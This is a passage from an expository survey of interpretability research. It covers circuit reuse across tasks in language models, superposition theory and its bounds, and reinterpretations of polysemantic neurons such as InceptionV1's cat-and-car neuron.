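Circuits for different tasks do not always overlap heavily. Merullo and colleagues also examined a task in which the model must complete a sentence with a later year than one already mentioned. Only four of the 18 components in that circuit appear in the colour circuit, and three appear in the name circuit. On the same measure, the name and colour circuits each share almost 90% of their heads with the other.

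The repair experiment is better evidence than the overlap. GPT-2 Medium gets only 49.6% of the colour questions right, although it always picks one of the three listed colours. The inhibition heads are active on these questions, but they spread their attention over all the colours, so they do not help exclude the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no previously correct answer became wrong.

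This does not mean that the model was close to solving the task, because pointing the heads at the wrong colours requires already knowing which ones are wrong. The negative mover head also provides weak evidence of reuse. It lowers the score of anything it attends to, so directing it at wrong answers should help whether or not the two tasks share a circuit. The inhibition heads are more informative because most of their effect passes through other parts of the circuit. Changing them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit, and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. This comes close to passing the interchange test, although the researchers imposed the attention pattern by hand instead of copying it from the name task.

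The result may not hold in larger models. In a preliminary comparison of the ten most important heads for each task, the two tasks shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, five of the ten heads that matter most for names in GPT-2 XL do the same job on colours, though other heads matter more for colours. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a bigger network has more paths for the same computation. It may have enough room to keep several copies of a useful part, which would reduce the need to share one copy between tasks.

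### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A more recent example involves addition, a function that is easier to state. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They used features from a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP layers, so their account can only be as accurate as the imitation.

The model uses two paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer. In it, features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activate a feature for "a sum near 92". The other finds the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Combining the two paths gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

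The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like one entry in a table of one-digit sums. It is also active in text that contains no plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, it is active just before the minute at which an observation ended. The observation began at minute 6 and the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts 45. In a list of academic references, it is active just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995.

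The developers checked the second case by intervening. Suppressing the feature changed the predicted year, and replacing it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9. This is good evidence for the same function and for dependence. The evidence for interchange is indirect, since the developers swapped one table entry for another within the citation and did not copy activity from a sum into the citation.

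The table entries can also contribute to longer calculations. When the model completes (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 make "9" a more likely answer, but they also activate features that lead to 27. Features that represent the type of expression seem to determine which effect is stronger. The developers describe this part of the mechanism more tentatively, and they do not explain how the model detects that a journal reference requires addition, or how it finds the two numbers to add.

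A person can understand the shared part of this circuit at a glance, but nobody has yet explained the routing. Only some of the routing belongs in r, because the model would also have to find the two numbers if it had a separate addition table for journal references. In this case one explanation covers the table, but each new use raises a further question about how the model reaches it. This counts against the view that a subroutine serving ten tasks needs only one explanation.

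### Shared components or general infrastructure

Merullo and colleagues compared a few circuits in detail. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran a broader check on five open models with two to four billion parameters each. The six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions, the name task, a multiple-choice task about coloured objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used automated methods to estimate the importance of every component. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of its prompts.

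They then tested whether a task's circuit was consistent, meaning that the same components recur from prompt to prompt, and specific, meaning that ablating it harms its own task more than others. When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the circuits were consistent. With one of the two automated methods, the task's circuit typically covered 88.6% of the components that mattered on a single prompt. But the circuits were hardly specific. With that method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.

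The circuits in one model, Llama-3.2-3B, suggest why. Seventeen components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, half of the model's total. Of the three attention heads, one mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, which is common in inactive heads. The other two attend to relevant words whatever the task.

The 17 components pass the dependence test, but so would anything the model needs to process text at all, so the test doesn't settle whether they are reused subroutines. Li and Subramani suggest that the MLP blocks may do general work such as storing knowledge and turning tokens into useful representations. If a block does the same general work in every task, it is a reused subroutine by the definition used so far, but knowing that both addition and science questions depend on it reveals little about how the model does either. Alternatively,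 different tasks may use different neurons among the thousands in each block, in which case the tasks share only the block that contains those neurons.

The results for individual neurons seem to favour the second explanation. Neuron-level circuits had almost no overlap between tasks, apart from the two sets of science questions, and ablating a task's own circuit lowered its score by 27 to 29 points more than ablating another task's circuit did. However, the neurons that recurred across a task's prompts made up only about 4% of those that mattered on any one prompt. If two addition problems mostly use different neurons, the lack of neurons common to addition and logic is weak evidence that the two tasks share no subroutine. A subroutine might be spread over many neurons, with each input using only a few. Li and Subramani found much the same pattern in Gemma 2 when they used sparse autoencoder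 features instead of neurons.

The measured overlap also depends on the method used to find the circuits. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits), the circuits that the two automated methods found for the same task scored 0.23. The circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks scored 0.56 on average. An overlap score is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison made by the same method.

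Li and Subramani cite the 78% figure as an example of overlap that need not reflect a shared algorithm. Their caution is reasonable, but their explanation, general-purpose MLP blocks, cannot account for this overlap because Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads in the name and colour circuits. Merullo and colleagues also compared it with the low overlap for the year task and ran the repair experiment as a causal test. The caution applies more strongly to studies that report only overlap.

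A circuit can overlap heavily with another and still perform the other's task poorly. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained one small transformer on ten string operations, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting were among those that overlapped most, with about 60% of the smaller circuit in a pair contained in the larger one. Yet the swap circuit on its own reversed only 27% of strings correctly.

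Copying gave better evidence of reuse. The circuits for swapping and repeating could also copy strings, while the copy circuit could do neither of those tasks, and most of the copy circuit lay inside the larger circuits. We would expect this if the larger circuits contained a copying subroutine, though Mondorf and colleagues leave open whether they do. The researchers also merged pairs of circuits. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could repeat just the last symbol of a string, but their union did so with 78% accuracy. However, merging reduced the repeat circuit's accuracy at plain copying from 90% to 80%.

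### Specialised parts and narrow rules

Other studies looked for reuse and did not find it. In 2020, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber searched trained networks for the weights that each function needs. One of their tasks required a network to add two separate pairs of numbers. A single addition routine would have been enough, but the network used largely different weights for each pair. The network was somewhat modular, since it had specialised parts, but it had learned the same operation twice.

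The break-even condition may explain this. With two uses, sharing makes the network smaller only if the routing for each use is less than half the size of the addition routine. The two pairs arrive at different inputs and their sums leave at different outputs, so a shared routine would need connections to bring both pairs to the same place and then keep the results apart. Two copies may well have been smaller than one shared routine plus its routing. If so, the lack of reuse is compatible with a preference for compact solutions.

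In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues studied how language models do arithmetic. They found many neurons that each apply a narrow rule, but no general procedure. For example, one neuron might respond when the first number lies in a certain range and raise the scores of answers that fit. Together these rules usually give the answer, though no single rule is enough.

This is compatible with the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also a narrow rule, of no use for 34 + 52, but the model uses it in many contexts. A network can therefore reuse subroutines across contexts without having compressed the task itself very far. The transformers that learned modular addition, by contrast, had one rule for all possible sums but only one context in which to use it. Narrow rules may also help explain why Li and Subramani found so few neurons shared between prompts, since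 different sums would use different rules.

### Two-step questions and duplicated facts

Some duplication follows from the architecture. To complete "The river that runs through the city where the Louvre stands is the", a model has to get from the Louvre to Paris and from Paris to the Seine. It needs the same fact about Paris and the Seine to answer a direct question about Paris. If the model stores this fact in an early layer, it has passed that layer by the time it has identified Paris, and it cannot go back. Wang, Yue and colleagues argued in 2024 that a transformer therefore has to store another copy of the facts it needs for the second step in its later layers.

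Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested this with 40,000 invented facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and on two-step questions made from 95% of them. The other 5% were isolated facts, which the model saw only on their own.

The model learned the isolated facts but could use them only in the first step of a two-step question. It learned to answer new two-step questions perfectly when they were built from the ordinary facts, and with more training it also improved on questions that began with an isolated fact. When the second step needed an isolated fact, its accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long it trained.

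Zhang and colleagues found that the intermediate answer, "Paris" in the example above, is in place by layer 5. In what amounts to an interchange test, they then replaced the network's representation of the intermediate answer with one taken from a different fact that has the same answer, as if swapping in the "Paris" from a question about the Eiffel Tower. Early in training, this usually made the final answer wrong. Later it usually did not, and success on this test rose with accuracy on new two-step questions. The first step had thus learned to produce its result in a common format that the second step could use whatever the starting point.

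The failure lay in the later layers. When the model answers a single question, it has found the answer by layer 5, and the remaining layers only translate it into an output. A single matrix could reproduce this translation almost perfectly. For an isolated fact, training never required the later layers to do more, so they could not look the fact up, even though the network stored it a few layers below.

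Zhang and colleagues fixed this in two ways, which correspond to the two sides of the break-even condition. One fix in effect made a second copy of the facts. They trained the later layers further on the isolated facts, presented as internal vectors instead of tokens and without any two-step questions, and accuracy improved substantially. But storing the answers to 40,000 facts takes about 440,000 bits, at 11 bits per answer, and a full second copy would take another 440,000. The other fix let both steps use the same layers.

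### Looped transformers

A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times, so an early layer can process the output of a later one. Something similar happens when a language model writes out its reasoning, because each word it writes, such as "Paris", becomes part of the input to the first layer.

Zhang and colleagues gave the first four and last four layers of their model the same weights, so it ran one four-layer block twice. They also tried this with a Llama-based design, and with real facts from the knowledge base Wikidata phrased in ordinary language. The table gives the looped models' accuracy on new two-step questions.

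| Design and data | Neither fact isolated | First fact isolated | Second fact isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, invented facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama style, invented facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 style, real facts | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama style, real facts | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The last two columns show the cases where the standard model had stayed near chance. Looping therefore removed most of the problem, and the remaining errors suggest a drawback of the routing. The block receives token vectors on its first pass and its own output on the second, so it can look up "Paris" both times only if the two vectors for "Paris" are similar. In the standard model, the intermediate answer at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero with the same entity at layer 1 (identical directions would give 1). In the looped model the similarity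 was 0.81.

*DiscoLoop* (2026) reports the same difficulty. Its looped transformer learned all its training examples and combined facts on the second pass, as intended, but was much less reliable outside the training distribution. The paper points to a mismatch between the clean token vectors that enter the first loop and the noisier vectors that enter the second. Sharing weights between loops avoids storing a second copy, but the network still has to learn a common format for the inputs to both loops.

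These experiments show that reuse helps a network generalise, at least on two-step questions. They do not show that training tends to produce reuse, because the designers built the sharing into the architecture. The standard transformer had no built-in sharing, and it stored the facts only where training had required them.

A looped network can still do different things on different passes. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained looped transformers to follow paths through a graph in which each node leads to exactly one other node. The network had to find the node eight steps from the start. With eight loops, it took one step per loop on some inputs, but on others it advanced about two steps per loop and then stayed at the answer for the remaining loops.

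Wu and colleagues then showed that they could control which operation the loop performed without changing the network's weights. After the network had reached its answer in six loops, they passed its activations through a small linear map and ran the loop once more. The map treats each token separately, so it cannot follow the graph itself. With one map, the extra loop moved one step further along the path in 99.6% of cases, and with another, it moved two steps in 98.2%. Without any map, it moved one step in 48.2%. When they applied the one-step map three times in a row, accuracy fell to 56.3%.

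Part of the difference comes from the attention patterns. In experiments on three such networks, copying only these patterns from runs with the one-step map into runs without it raised the share of one-step moves from 39.2% to 61.6%. Copying in the opposite direction lowered it from 99.7% to 68.1%. The result was clearer in Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, on questions about an object that passes from person to person. After additional training, it answered none of the 256 eight-step questions correctly without a map and 251 with one. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads into the runs without a map was enough to get 248 right.

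The looped block applies the same function on every pass, but it can advance the task by one step, two steps or none, depending on the activations it receives. Someone who had worked out what the block does on one pass would still have to find out what it does on the next. Reusing the same weights on every pass keeps the network compact, but much of what a reader would want to know about the computation is in the activations.

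## Superposition: storing and computing more features than there are neurons

Reuse saves space when several tasks need the same computation. Superposition saves space even when the tasks have nothing in common. It represents more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, which is the error that one feature introduces when another is read. If a layer has more features than neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron, which bears on the argument's third premise, that internal quantities often match neither single neurons nor familiar concepts.

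### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to analyse completely. These networks compress a list of features x into a shorter list h and then try to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and b is a bias, a constant that the network adds to each reading. In the training data, each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A feature's sparsity is the probability that it is zero.

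In one experiment, the network was trained to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When all five were always active, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so the overlap between their directions is cos 72°, or 0.31. Corners that are not neighbours are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. Suppose that feature 1 is active at full strength and the others are absent. The readings are then:

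| Feature | Raw reading | After ReLU | After ReLU, with longer directions and a negative bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (active) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 (neighbours) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 (the others) | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU removes the negative errors. A bias of −0.31 would remove the positive ones too, but it would also reduce the correct reading to 0.69. The network can compensate by lengthening the directions. If their length is 1.2 instead of 1, the raw readings grow by a factor of about 1.45, and a bias of −0.45 then gives exactly the right answer. This works only for features at full strength, since a feature with a value of 0.5 is now read as 0.28. The trained networks had a slight negative bias, which is a compromise between removing the errors and preserving the correct readings.

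The scheme also fails when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, they partly cancel, and both read 0. Feature 2, which is absent but lies between them, reads 0.45. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are active on only 8% of inputs, so such mistakes do little harm overall. At 50% sparsity, two or more are active on 81% of inputs.

Elhage and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula. For a network without ReLU, the loss behaves like

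Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows with every overlap. Without ReLU, it is never worth representing more features than there are dimensions. With ReLU, negative overlaps cost nothing as long as only one feature is active, and a bias can cancel small positive ones.

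Features in real data do not occur independently. In pictures of animals, fur and ears tend to appear together. The toy networks assigned perpendicular directions, where possible, to features that often occurred together, and opposite directions to features that never occurred together. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

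Only a few directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another in two dimensions, but that number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. By contrast, at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions.

The overlap between two random directions in n dimensions is a sum of n small products, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. The total is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. The chance that it exceeds ε is at most about 2e^(−nε²/2), which shrinks exponentially as n grows. If we pick 20,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, probably no two of them will overlap by more than 0.2. In 2,000 dimensions, we could pick 400 million with the same result.

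A network can use this room only if few features are active at once. Each active feature adds a small error to the reading of every other feature, and in n dimensions the errors from k active features add up to roughly √(k/n). In 1,000 dimensions, the typical error is 0.1 with 10 active features and 0.32 with 100.

### Computing pairwise ANDs

The pentagon network only returns the features it received. A layer in a real network has to compute new ones, such as "this text is about a landmark and it is in Italy". Computation in superposition means computing more functions than the layer has neurons, so the functions share neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that separate circuits would need two neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative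 values. The trained network shared its neurons among the inputs instead.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study a more demanding task in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. Given m features, each either 0 or 1, a layer must compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can do this for one pair, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives the right answer in all four cases. But with 1,000 features, this approach takes 499,500 neurons, one for each pair.

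Their construction needs far fewer:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, and let it output the number of active features in its subset minus 1, or zero if that is negative. The neuron then stays at zero unless at least two of its features are active.
2. To find the AND of features A and B, average the outputs of all the neurons that are connected to both.

For illustration, suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and each feature has a one-in-ten chance of being connected to any given neuron. Any two features then have about ten neurons in common. If features A, B and C are active, the average output of the neurons common to A and B is about 1.1. For A and an absent feature D, the average is about 0.2, because a few of their common neurons are also connected to B or C. For two absent features, it is about 0.03. A threshold of 0.5 therefore correctly identifies whether both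 features in a typical pair are active. Ten neurons is a small sample, so the threshold will give the wrong answer for some pairs, but a wider layer makes these errors rarer.

The method relies heavily on sparsity. If 30 features were active instead of three, a typical neuron would be connected to three of them, and nearly every pair would appear to be active. Adding more features that are usually absent does much less harm, because absent features contribute nothing to the count.

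This assumes that each feature has its own input. In a real network, the inputs would themselves be in superposition, and each neuron would pick up interference from them. For this case, Hänni and colleagues give a headline figure of about m^(2/3) neurons, though one of their theorems gives a smaller one, √m. If m is a million, m^(2/3) is 10,000, while the number of pairs is about 500 billion.

However, these figures leave out logarithmic factors, which can be enormous. Even for inputs that are not in superposition, the proof uses a number of neurons proportional to (log m)⁸. With natural logarithms, (log m)⁸ is more than a billion when m is a million. The theorems establish how the number of neurons grows as m increases, but not whether the construction would save any neurons in a layer of realistic size.

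### Error correction

Errors also accumulate in deep networks. The outputs for A and B above are close to 0 or 1 but not exact, so a second layer would compute with these errors and add its own. Over many layers, the error can grow exponentially.

Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the computing layers with error-correction layers. Each error-correction layer reduces the interference in the features it receives. It can do this because each feature must be 0 or 1, so a reading of 0.9 can only be a 1 with some error. If features could take any value, 0.9 might be correct. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may well use such features.

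The error correction works for up to about n^1.5 features in a layer of n neurons. Within that limit, a network with twice as many layers as the computation has steps gets the right answer on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs.

### Lower bounds

Adler and Shavit (2024) use a counting argument in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* to prove that no construction can do much better. Suppose a network must compute 1,000 outputs, each the AND of a particular pair chosen from 1,000 input features. Specifying one of the 499,500 possible pairs takes about 19 bits, so specifying all 1,000 outputs takes about 19,000 bits. The weights must contain this information, because networks for different lists of pairs differ only in their weights. If each weight holds 8 bits, the network needs at least about 2,400 weights. A square matrix with that many entries has 49 rows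 and 49 columns, so the layer needs at least 49 neurons.

In general, a network that computes m′ features in this way needs at least on the order of m′ log m′ parameters and √(m′ log m′) neurons. The bound holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections, and a version of it holds for networks that make some errors. Adler and Shavit also give an error-free construction that comes close to the bound. The table compares these results for a million features, using natural logarithms and ignoring constant factors.

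| Task | Neurons needed | For m′ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing m′ features | log m′ | 14 |
| Computing them, lower bound | √(m′ log m′) | 3,700 |
| Computing them, Adler and Shavit's construction | √m′ × log m′ | 14,000 |
| Computing them, one neuron each | m′ | 1,000,000 |

The bound on parameters is really a bound on description length. Superposition can greatly reduce the number of neurons a network needs, but not the number of bits needed to specify which functions it computes. A complete explanation of a network that computes a million unrelated functions has to cover all million, however few neurons they occupy. The explanation can be shorter only if the functions are related, for instance because they share a subroutine.

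The bound does not apply to computing every pairwise AND, because there is no choice of pairs to record. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights is very likely to represent all the ANDs. Whatever reads the layer's output must then contain the information about which ones matter.

### Many small networks in one

In *Circuits in Superposition*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel proposed a way to fit many small neural networks into one larger network. Their calculation of how errors spread through several layers was wrong, and Linda Linsefors and Bushnaq published a corrected version, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, in 2025.

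Suppose there are T small networks with d neurons per layer, and a large network has n neurons per layer, fewer than the Td needed to give each small network its own. At most z of the small networks are active on any one input. The construction copies each neuron of a small network onto several neurons of the large network, say six, and reads its value by averaging the copies. Any two neurons from different small networks share at most one neuron of the large network, so a single unrelated neuron can disturb only one of the six copies. The assignment changes from layer to layer so that the same small networks do not keep disturbing one another.

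The largest error comes from networks that are supposed to be inactive. Signals from the active networks leak into them, pass through their weights, and leak back into the active networks in the next layer as noise. To limit this noise, the construction relies on small networks that output zero when their input is only slightly above zero. The problem first appears in the second layer, so experiments with a single layer of neurons do not show it.

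Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of small networks that fit is about

T = n²/(z²d²)

The small networks' combined parameters, Td² per layer, can therefore be no more than the large network's n² parameters divided by z². The number of d-dimensional features that a layer can store without computing on them is again far larger, because it grows exponentially with n.

A follow-up post, *Rotations in Superposition*, tested the construction in a network with hand-set weights. Each small network had four neurons per layer and rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle, but only if a switch was on. The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer and held 557 small networks. Without superposition it would have had room for 250, and the formula gives a limit of 62,500 with one active at a time.

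Even this was difficult. With one small network active, the average error stayed below that of a trivial guess for the first four of five rotations, but the worst error stayed below it for only the first two. With three active, at least one small network failed on the first rotation. Once the errors were large enough to switch on neurons that should have been off, those neurons let through more noise, which switched on more neurons.

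In a comment on the post, one of the researchers says that the method works when T(d/n)² is below 0.004. At this width, that allows 250 small networks, the same number that fit without superposition. If the same condition held for a network ten times as wide, it could fit ten times as many small networks as it could with separate neurons.

The post concludes that independent computations take up a lot of space in a network, and suggests that language models may need fewer of them than their abilities seem to require. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so a model could use the same neurons for both instead of two separate circuits. If so, models would have a reason to reuse computations when space is short. Bushnaq adds that in his very early results from splitting the weights of GPT-2 Small into simple parts, layers rarely had more parts than neurons.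 If that holds, GPT-2 Small is far below the theoretical limit, and anyone inspecting it would have fewer circuits to explain.

### Whether training finds such solutions

Training will not necessarily find a construction that exists, and a promising early example turned out to be misleading. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The network achieved a lower loss than the naive solution, which computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the other 50.

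Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to an accident of the design. The network represented its inputs as nearly perpendicular directions, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Because the directions overlapped slightly, a little of each input ended up in the outputs for the others. Bhagat and colleagues show that this was equivalent to training the neurons on the target

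y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes the inputs together. The network could lower its loss by fitting Mx, without computing any extra ReLUs. When the researchers set M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. A random M restored the advantage, which grew with the size of M up to a point.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and tried different losses. With the usual squared error, the network still learned half the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, as it did with every other exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8.

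The choice of loss function matters because superposition replaces a few large errors with many small ones. As an invented example, suppose two features are each active once, at full strength. A naive network computes one perfectly and misses the other completely, for a single error of 1. Each time one of the features is active, a network in superposition has an error of 0.2 on that feature and 0.1 on each of 50 other outputs.

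| Network | Sum of squared errors | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 1 |
| In superposition | 1.08 | 0.013 |

Squared error slightly favours the naive network, while fourth-power error overwhelmingly favours superposition. Neither paper tested cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models. Cross-entropy also penalises complete failures heavily, because it grows without limit as the probability assigned to the correct answer approaches zero, but this alone doesn't show that it would lead to the same solution.

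### The code that training found

The network trained on the fourth power used a simple code in which each input had strong connections to five to seven of the 50 neurons, with weights of around 0.34, and very weak negative connections to the rest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the strongly connected neurons the input's codeword. Each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights were almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, so the network recovered each feature from essentially the same neurons that encoded it.

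To test this account, the researchers took the activations that one input produced and placed them on another input's codeword neurons. Whenever the two codewords were the same length, the strongest output was the one for the second codeword. The researchers also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: a weight for connections inside a codeword, a weight for connections outside it, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the original, compared with about 28 times for the naive solution.

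Hänni and colleagues had proposed random sparse codes of this kind, so the match with theory is encouraging. But the task is only a small step beyond storage. ReLU copies positive inputs unchanged, so the network only has to compute whether to block an input. The network also has only one layer of neurons, so it avoids the noise that builds up in deeper networks. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks would learn anything like error correction.

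Other trained networks vary in the circuits they learn. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite concurrent work by Gibson, whose networks also learned binary codes when they had to identify which inputs were active. Adler and Shavit report that one of their techniques later appeared in small trained networks. By contrast, *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a toy model of the pairwise-AND task, although most theoretical constructions rely on sparse weights. Linsefors has preliminary evidence that noise affects sparsity. Her one-layer networks, trained on squared error, learned sparse connections only when she added noise to the inputs to imitate a deeper network.

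### Consequences for an inspector

Researchers don't yet know whether superposition explains the polysemantic neurons in real language models. If a real layer worked like the 50-neuron network, examining its neurons one at a time would reveal little. Each neuron would respond to about 11 unrelated inputs. Ablating it would slightly weaken all 11 functions but eliminate none, since each function would still have four or more neurons left, so an ablation experiment could make every neuron look unimportant.

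It would also be easy to find features that the network does not use. In a wide enough random layer, a researcher could read off the AND of any two input features, even though nothing in the network depends on it. Hänni and colleagues therefore warn that finding a feature in a network's activations is not strong evidence that the network uses it. Activation patching can test whether it does, but the change has to be large enough, because a network with error correction would cancel small changes. Hänni and colleagues cite weak evidence of such error correction in GPT-2 Small, whose outputs barely change when its activations change slightly.

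The number of features could also make networks hard to inspect. Hänni and colleagues estimate that a layer with n dimensions could compute with around n² features, which would be about 17 million for a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Bushnaq's early results suggest that real models may have far fewer circuits than the limit allows, but these results come from one small model.

The 50-neuron network also gives some support to the view that compression makes networks easier to read. Its 10,000 weights take up 320,000 bits at 32 bits each. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a code that assigns five neurons to each feature and performs about as well as the three-number version of the trained network. That code takes about 21 bits per feature, or 2,100 bits, plus the three numbers. But the researchers chose the 100 inputs and the function themselves, so they already knew what each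 set of five neurons stood for. In a language model, an inspector would have to discover both the features and the code.

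## Neurons with several meanings: arbitrary packing or one concept with branches

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early network for classifying images. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, describes it as a neuron that "responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*).

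Superposition became the standard explanation for why an image classifier would use one neuron to detect both cats and cars, which had no apparent purpose. Cats and cars seldom appear in the same photograph, so one neuron can represent both with little interference, and later layers can use other neurons to distinguish them. Under this explanation, many other pairs would have worked just as well, so knowing what activates a neuron would reveal very little about what the network is doing. Researchers would first have to separate the features with a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder.

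### Polysemantic neurons and superposition can occur separately

Superposition is only one possible explanation for a polysemantic neuron. Suppose a layer has two features, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons that can take negative values. One neuron's activation is x₁ + x₂ and the other's is x₁ − x₂. Both neurons respond to both features, so they may well look polysemantic. But this isn't superposition, because the layer has as many dimensions as features and the features' directions are perpendicular. Adding or subtracting the two activations recovers each feature with no interference.

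A network can also have superposition without polysemantic neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that this is the normal state of a well-trained transformer close to its full capacity. She expects superposition in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in the MLP neurons. She thinks superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, and that error correction would probably not be worthwhile. She also notes that a method for splitting weights into simple parts, from other researchers at Cammarata's company, found fewer parts in use in the MLP layers than there were neurons.

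Even when several features share a neuron, an observer may not notice. If the neuron responds to six kinds of car, most people would call it a car neuron.

### The V-shape neuron

Cammarata now thinks that he and his colleagues misread the cat and car neuron. On 15 October 2026 he published an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, on the site of Goodfire, the interpretability company where he works. He argues that ordinary and mostly fixable problems, rather than superposition, made InceptionV1 look so tangled.

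He had seen hundreds of times the grid of images that activate the neuron. In a passage that the newsletter thezvi quotes, he describes taking a few seconds, for the first time, to consider what single thing the images might have in common. He concluded that the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car both contain.

People can easily invent a label for a neuron after seeing what it responds to. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, and suggests that the network might have learned to detect things manufactured in Italy. That label could be right, or it could reflect the ingenuity of whoever thought of it. Researchers can find out by testing whether it predicts the neuron's response to new inputs.

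The V shape does fairly well on this test. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. The V shape less obviously explains the cat legs in the original description. But Cammarata reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose common to cars, dogs and other objects, so this neuron does not seem to be an isolated case.

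### Recursive generalisation

For most mixed neurons whose meanings don't share a single shape, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron first learns one thing and then extends to related things, as a branch grows smaller branches. His main example is a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary. The idea first appeared in a 2021 paper he co-wrote, but he had not yet watched neurons develop during training.

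Other neurons seem to mix unrelated meanings until they are examined more closely. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into what looks like random letters. The decoded addresses and the translated Bengali both contained "pr" words. Another neuron, for the *Titanic*, seemed to respond to unrelated things because the analysis tool examined only the text before each activation. The neuron often responded where the next word was "boat".

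### Why branching is a form of reuse

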